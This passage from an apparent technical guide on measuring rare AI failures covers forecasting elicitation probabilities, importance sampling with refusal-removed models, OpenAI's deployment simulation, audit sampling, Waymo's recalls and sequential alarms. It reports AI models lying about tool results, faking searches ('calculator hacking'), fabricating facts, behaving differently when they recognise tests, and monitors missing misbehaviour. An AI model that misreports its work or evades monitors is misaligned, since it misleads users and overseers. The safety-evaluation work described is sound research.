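| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 1,000 |

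A team that sees one failure needs about 4.7 million trials to bound the failure rate at one in a million, instead of the 3 million needed with no failures. Few teams run tests of that size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

The bound also holds only if the test cases resemble real use. Three million trials in English without a failure don't bound the failure rate in Welsh. Similarly, three million trials made by sending 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each cover only those 1,000 prompts.

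The bound also depends on the grader noticing failures. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check on a monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. For each known case, the testers removed that type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type nobody had thought of. The monitor gave 95% of the level-3 cases at least a 2, but fewer than half of them a 3.

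### Measuring how close each query comes to failing

Recording only a pass or a fail loses information. A language model usually picks each word at random from weighted options, so the same request can get 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

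Jones and colleagues call the chance that a random reply to a query shows some unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that has never failed in testing still has an elicitation probability, which may be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the team can calculate the probability with little compute by multiplying the model's probabilities for each word.

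Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$P\big(p_{\text{elicit}} \geq Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}$$

A test of 1,000 queries can directly give a rough estimate of $Q(100)$, but not of $Q(100{,}000)$, which describes the worst query in a deployment a hundred times larger than the test.

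### Extending the line

To estimate that value, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, in which the share of values above $x$ is

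$$S(x) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

The approximation works for large $x$, where the inner exponential is tiny and $1 - e^{-\epsilon} \approx \epsilon$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln S(x) \approx -(x-\mu)/\beta$, which is a straight line. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and undoing the conversion gives the probability:

$$\psi_n = \mu + \beta \ln n, \qquad -\ln Q(n) = e^{-\mu}\, n^{-\beta}$$

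So every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again each time queries become ten times rarer.

| One query in | Reaches an elicitation probability of | Basis |
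| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | Test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-4.5}$, or 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-2.5}$, or 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The method uses the ten highest scores from the test. It pairs the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores with a share of $i/(m+1)$, fits a line through the ten points by least squares and extends it.

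The same line can be used to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability passes some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment is harmful, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. The second can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

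### How well the forecasts held

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

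The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. The average was this large because some forecasts missed by a very wide margin. Many of the probabilities were so small that a fifty-fold error made no practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

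Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Defining harm as one exact sentence can miss replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a key ingredient or step. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

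Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes using a few thousand queries to make forecasts for millions. The worst-query tests stopped at 90,000 queries, because checking a forecast for a million queries requires running a million queries. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments show how well the method works when the number of queries changes, but not when people ask different things.

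### When the line comes out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where this method's errors come from. They compare the forecast $\hat{Q}$ with the highest score $Y$ that turns up in deployment:

$$\hat{Q} - Y = T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

$T$ is random sampling noise, and with ten points it makes the forecast too high on average. Among 1,000 test queries, the method treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The method treats the tenth-highest score as one in 100, close to its average of one in 105. The top score is therefore further out than the method assumes, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. Overestimating is the safer error, and this bias probably partly explains why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates.

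$C$ appears when the tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if the scores level off as queries get rarer, and too low if they accelerate.

$G$ is the most worrying term. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that gets past the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. In that case, all ten points on the line come from ordinary queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten that use the trick, and their scores may be far above the line.

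Real prompts produce underestimates like this. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to share them. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for each substance from a single prompt to one model, so the queries probably varied less and included fewer surprises.

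Fitting the line better can't solve this problem if ordinary queries carry no information about the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, using what they call *forecastability training*. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In an artificial game where a model guards a password, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

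A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version of the experiment without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a risk score. For the toxic prompts, the researchers used a variant that keeps the model close to the original. This variant reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

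The largest model trained with this method had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs about as many training prompts as the model will receive in deployment. If the rare trick is missing from those prompts too, nothing in training would make the model predictable on it.

### Making rare outputs common

Extrapolation starts from each query's elicitation probability, which takes a lot of sampling to measure when any harmful reply counts as a failure. If the probability is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 replies has only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one.

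*Importance sampling* avoids most of this cost by drawing replies from a different model that fails often, then correcting for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the unsafe one does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ replies drawn from the unsafe model, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

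Suppose 250 of the unsafe model's 500 replies are harmful. If the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give those replies, their average weight is 0.0002. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Such estimates are correct on average as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful reply that the original could. But if the unsafe model tends to fail in different ways from the original, most of the weights are tiny and a rare one is enormous, so most estimates are too low.

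Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal signals to make it less likely to refuse. They can keep it close to the original model by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the unsafe model write only the first few words. An automatic search picks the settings. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

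The researchers had no way to check the smallest estimates. They report a probability of five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, a rate too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary replies. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge carry over into the estimates.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the target. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter, and a team has to estimate the failure rate for many wordings and study how the estimates are distributed.

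Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend a model in varying proportions with a version of it whose refusals have been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows, so they extrapolate the line to 100% to estimate the original model's rate.

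With up to 30 times fewer replies, this method matched ordinary sampling at separating requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never do, and it did better than importance sampling. The comparison measures how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates are equally accurate. The straight line is an empirical finding from one small model, Qwen 3 4B.

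### Replaying old conversations with a new model

These methods estimate how a model responds to a given set of queries, but a developer also needs queries that resemble real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took such queries from OpenAI's records.

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random conversations from the current model's recent use, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
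2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use an automatic grader to count each known kind, and take its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories ranged from hate and sexual content to lying about a tool's results.

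The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but the researchers first looked at the outcomes the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to those outcomes.

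Here are seven of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies. The error factor is the larger of the last two rates divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
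| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

One comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before and that covers only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. The difficult prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the four models, so they could not distinguish between models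 whose real rates were, in order, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000.

The researchers also compared the simulation with a tougher baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. The simulation's forecast was closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average on the score they had chosen in advance. Before they corrected a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates, the simulation had appeared to be closer in 12 categories and slightly better on average.

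Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8. This emphasis selects categories by their outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma, and a forecast of no change is certain to be off by at least that factor in all 11. Among the 8 categories where the simulation predicted a change of at least that size, its forecast was closer than the old rate in 4.

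### The typical error and the worst one

The old rates' median error factor for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, is about 1.5, the same as the simulation's. Their largest error was a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

That 21-fold miss concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a retrospective test, the automatic search of simulated replies found it, so the method would have revealed this new misbehaviour before release. For GPT-5.4, when the behaviour was already known, the simulation forecast that it would become much rarer, but it became three times more common.

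To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. This gap was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live version, and they have since fixed this. Further forecasts are needed to show whether the fix prevents large misses.

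Even with that fix, the study would reveal little about very rare failures. The least common of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 occurred about once in 45,000 replies. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about ten times in every hundred million real conversations.

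The median error doesn't show how large the worst errors are, since it would still be a factor of 1.5 if the forecast for calculator hacking had been wrong by a factor of 2,000. Calculator hacking does little harm, but the simulation also underestimated extremism by a factor of 3.5 and encouragement of emotional dependence by a factor of 3. For a harmful behaviour, a developer should allow for an error as large as the largest seen so far.

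Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the imbalance. This would apply importance sampling to the users' messages as well as the model's replies. It would still miss failures that arise only when a new model is given abilities that no old conversation used.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and the simulation does help with this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

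Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their commands can change files or websites, and an untested model shouldn't make those changes for real. For coding agents, a second language model simulated the tools' responses. When the simulator had only the conversation to work from, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to other services.

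### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat test correctly predicted which would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

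Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to detect some kinds of deception. When the researchers withheld it, the average error factor for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Using WildChat, they even detected GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one, although the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before that model existed.

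Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so the sample offers few chances for a model to misreport a long piece of work.

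## Searching the records for rare, costly failures

The records of a system in use may contain failures that testing missed. The *audit sample* is the set of records that people choose to read to find these failures. Because a random sample will usually miss rare failures, auditors start with the records most likely to contain one.

### Where to look first

The invented model B made 100,000 forecasts, and ten of them were off by 5,000 minutes. If these were delivery forecasts, a team could use five signals to decide which to check.

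| Signal | Deliveries it puts first | Failures it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible cost | Medicine and urgent machine parts | Urgent parcels whose contents nobody recorded |
| Surprise | Arrival times that the forecast made very unlikely | Parcels with a missing or wrong outcome, such as one scanned as delivered but left at the wrong house |
| Disagreement between models | Parcels for which a second model gave a very different date | Mistakes that both models make |
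| Unfamiliar inputs | Parcels unlike those in the training data | Ordinary-looking parcels on a route where conditions have changed |
| Complaints and near misses | Parcels that customers complained about, and medicine that arrived an hour before the patient ran out | Customers who don't know about the failure or can't complain, and failures that come without warning |

Possible cost, disagreement and unfamiliar inputs are available as soon as the system makes a forecast. Surprise has to wait for the outcome.

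Surprise is also a poor signal by itself, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen even when the model is perfect. If every forecast correctly gives a 1% chance of a very late arrival, about 1,000 of the 100,000 parcels will be very late. Ranking the surprising cases by harm puts the late medicine ahead of the late socks.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Another model given the same ten seconds of data as Google's earthquake system might well have underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey too.

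A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are useful because they are usually much more common than disasters. For example, most of the patients that Epic's first sepsis model missed at Michigan still got antibiotics in time. A hospital that reviewed only the patients who came to harm would overlook most of the model's misses.

Flagging a record that ranks high on any one signal is safer than averaging the signals. A parcel of insulin with an ordinary route and no complaint would get a low average, even though an error could kill someone.

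### Checking 1,000 records

Suppose the signals flag 2,000 of the 100,000 records, and these include eight of the ten failures. The team reads 500 flagged records and 500 others, chosen at random within each group. Each flagged failure has a 25% chance of selection, and each of the other two has a chance of 500/98,000, or about 0.5%. The probability of missing all ten is about

$$0.75^8 \times 0.995^2 \approx 0.10 \times 0.99 \approx 0.10$$

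So the team has about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9.6% if it reads 1,000 records chosen uniformly.

Reading 1,000 flagged records and no others would raise the chance to 99.6%. The 500 unflagged records have only about a 1% chance of including a failure, but reading them tests whether the flags miss many failures. If the flags had missed 500 failures instead of two, the unflagged sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one.

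### From the cases found to a total

The team found failures mostly where it looked hardest, so it can't simply scale up its results. It has to weight each case by dividing by its chance of selection:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of records the team read, $c_i$ is the cost of the failure in record $i$ (zero if there was none) and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the team would select that record. To count failures instead of costs, the team sets $c_i$ to 1 for each failure.

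A flagged failure counts as 4, because the team read one in four flagged records. An unflagged failure counts as 196. On average the team finds two of the eight flagged failures and 2/196 of an unflagged one, so the average estimate is 2 × 4 + (2/196) × 196 = 10, which is correct. But no single check gives an estimate of 10:

| Estimated number of failures | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 26% |
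| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 21% |
| 16 | 9% |
| 20 to 32 | 3% |
| 196 or more | 1% |

The method is unbiased only because rare, enormous overestimates balance many underestimates. Finding a single unflagged failure adds 980,000 minutes to the estimate, when the true total for all ten failures is 50,000 minutes. The standard deviation of the estimated number of failures is about 20, compared with 31 for a uniform check of the same size. The flags made the team about nine times as likely to find a failure but improved its estimate of the total much less.

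Reporting the two groups separately is more informative. The team might estimate eight failures among the flagged records and report none found among the 500 unflagged records it read. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, 500 clean records give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, which allows for almost 600 failures among the 98,000 unflagged records. To lower that bound, the team has to read more unflagged records.

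The weights work only if every record had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the team reads every complaint, each complaint has a weight of 1. A failure the team learns about from a journalist has no known chance of selection, so the team should fix the problem but leave the case out of the weighted total.

### Slices that nobody defined

The ten failures may have something in common, such as all being refrigerated parcels that went through one depot at a weekend. A group of records with shared features is called a *slice*. Teams usually compare error rates across slices they thought of beforehand, such as cities or age groups, so the overall average can hide a problem in any other slice.

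*Slice discovery* methods look for these groups automatically. Many of them convert each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records have similar lists, and then look for clusters with many errors. Someone still has to work out what the records in a cluster have in common.

Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 with a method called Domino. They set up 1,235 tests on photographs, medical images and time series, each containing a slice of the data on which they knew the model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Since it missed most of them, a search that finds no bad slice is weak evidence that none exists.

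A search can also find slices that look bad only by chance. Suppose a team divides 100,000 records into 1,000 slices of 100, and every slice has the same 5% risk of an ordinary error. About 28 slices will still have ten or more errors, at least twice the average.

To keep the chance of any false find below 5%, the team would have to ignore every slice with fewer than 16 errors. But this rule would miss about 96% of slices with a true error rate of 10%. It is usually better to take the worst slices from the first search and check 100 new records from each. Of the 28 unlucky slices, on average fewer than one will have at least ten errors again, while a slice with a true error rate of 10% has a 55% chance of doing so.

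When failures are very rare, it is harder to rule out that a cluster arose by chance. If ten failures fall at random among the 1,000 slices, there is about a 4% chance that two land in the same one. If the team tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the records, the chance of seeing such a pair rises to about 59%. A pair is a good reason to read more records from that slice, but it doesn't show that the slice is worse than others.

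Small numbers are a problem even when there are only a few slices. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US insurers' research institute, describes a study in which researchers identified 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis without a human driver. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the robotaxis' overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but in Austin, one of the four cities in the study, it was higher.

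With 64 crashes divided among four cities, a few crashes can change one city's result a lot. Waymo's own newer data for Austin show 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. This makes a lasting problem in Austin less likely, but it doesn't prove that the earlier result was bad luck, because the two results cover different periods and count different crashes.

### Failures that set off no alarm

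In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. Ordinary service monitoring would not have revealed that the cases were fake, because it checks whether a system responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error message.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how common such failures are, using 36 incidents from public records, including court documents, regulators' filings, company reports and press articles. Bajaj labelled an incident *silent* if no monitoring alert went off and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Of the 36 incidents, 19 (53%) were silent.

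| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the measurements themselves were wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure, such as a server running out of memory | 4 | 0 |

The evaluation failures were silent by definition, and excluding them lowers the share of silent failures from 53% to 45% (14 of 31). The 53% rightly excludes another 14 incidents in the dataset, which were composites that Bajaj constructed from patterns in companies' failures.

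Bajaj alone decided which incidents to label silent. A second engineer classified 20 incidents by type and agreed on every one, but this check did not cover whether the incidents were silent. The labels also don't fit the paper's definition of silent failures as ones that take weeks or months to discover. In the safety and compliance group, 8 of 13 incidents were labeled silent, yet the median time to discovery was 72 hours, so at least two of the silent incidents must have been discovered within 72 hours.

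A larger problem is that some failures are more likely than others to enter public records. A fault that sets off an alarm and lasts two minutes rarely ends up in court, which makes silent failures look more common than they are, but failures that nobody discovers can't appear in the records, which makes silent failures look less common. The sample also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which most people would not call AI. The study therefore shows that serious failures can escape ordinary monitoring, but its 53% is not an estimate of how often they do.

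### Waymo's crash rate and its recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published some of the best safety figures for driverless cars, but in 2026 it recalled its whole driverless fleet more than once. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%.

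The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The 95% figure doesn't depend on this adjustment.

The recalls concern specific situations that the cars handled badly. Waymo reported two of them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more from November.

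| Situation | Known events | How it came to light | Where the fault lay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooded road | One, on 20 April | An empty car met floodwater on a 40 mph road | Response: the car detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping |
| Freeway construction zone | 13, in April and May | Waymo's safety committee reviewed incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area | Perception, response or both: cars failed to recognize the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards |
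| Closed freeway lane | 11, from 1 October to 9 November | Repeated incidents, which led California's regulator to act | Not yet explained publicly |
| Police officer directing traffic | One collision | The collision | Probably perception: something blocked the officer from view after the car had followed the officer's directions |

None of these descriptions lists a wrong prediction as the only cause. A wrong prediction could still have caused a bad response, since a car that slows down for floodwater may have underestimated what the water would do to it. The filing doesn't show whether this happened. The cause affects which repair would work, because better water detection would not have helped a car that had already detected the water.

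The construction-zone filing also shows how a near miss can fail to stand out. On 11 April, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix. The committee began reviewing that event on 20 April, the day after five more cars did the same. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo introduced measures to help the cars recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger in one of those cars, who said it "started freaking out" near a merge.

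According to NHTSA's document, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The closed-lane incidents came afterwards, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes that incident as viral.

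Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cites the construction-zone incidents and the police incident, and calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

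Waymo's crash rate can be low even though the hazard exists, because the rate counts only crashes that injure someone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane events, so they would not raise it. Even if all 24 construction-zone and closed-lane events had injured someone, adding them to the total through June would raise the rate only from 0.67 to about 0.76 per million miles, still 80% below the human figure.

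The average is also a poor guide to freeway risk. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), the company opened freeway trips to some riders only in November 2025. Judging that risk would require the number of freeway miles and, ideally, the number of times the cars encountered a closure and handled it correctly.

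A short run without injuries is also weak evidence of safety. If 24 independent events caused no collision, the true chance of a collision per event could still be as high as 12%, by the same 95% bound as before. These events were not independent, so the evidence is even weaker. Five happened in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so one flaw could put several cars among road workers in one night.

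In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, who writes about driverless car safety, doubts that Waymo checks its quick fixes well enough and asks how many other incidents led to a quick fix without a recall or a news story. Waymo's record with school buses gives some support to the doubt about its checks. In December 2025 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

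Outsiders can't answer Koopman's second question from recalls and news reports, because nobody knows how likely an incident is to appear in them. Waymo could compare its driving logs with official lists of road closures to find cars that drove in closed lanes, even when no passenger complained and nobody filmed them. Unplanned closures would not be on the lists, so the company would also need to check a random sample of other freeway trips.

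## Setting alarms that can be watched continuously

An audit covers past records, and a system can get worse between audits. To find out sooner, a team can have a program check the failure count every day, or after every case, and sound an alarm when failures become too common. But every extra check raises the overall chance of a false alarm caused by bad luck.

### Why a daily significance test fails

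An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if a team runs it once, on an amount of data chosen in advance. If the team runs it every day on that day's cases and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks ($1 - 0.95^{14}$) and 79% after 30 days.

False alarms still build up when each test uses all the data so far, though more slowly because consecutive tests overlap. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even if the model never changes.

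*Who Drifted* (2026) tested alarms for changes in a language model that grades other models' answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although the grader had not changed. An e-process on the same observations raised a false alarm in 3% of runs and caught 83–100% of real changes, depending on the change.

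A team could keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by giving each check a small share of that 5%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this makes the test slow to detect real changes, because it ignores the overlap between checks.

### Building an e-process for a failure rate

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, here the hypothesis that the system is still good enough. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1, no matter when someone decides to stop and look.

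Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, explain it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Getting rich is then evidence that it is false. A result called Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by luck:

$$P(E_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \leq \alpha$$

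With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at $20 would finish with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with $1.

Suppose a team tolerates a failure rate of 0.1% and fears a rate of 0.5%. After each case, it multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result at the feared rate divided by its probability at the tolerated rate. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.005/0.001 = 5, and a success by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. At the tolerated rate, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. At any lower rate the average multiplier is below 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds.

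Here is one possible run:

| Cases | Result | Evidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–99 | Successes | 0.67 |
| 100 | Failure | 3.4 |
| 101–299 | Successes | 1.5 |
| 300 | Failure | 7.6 |
| 301–449 | Successes | 4.2 |
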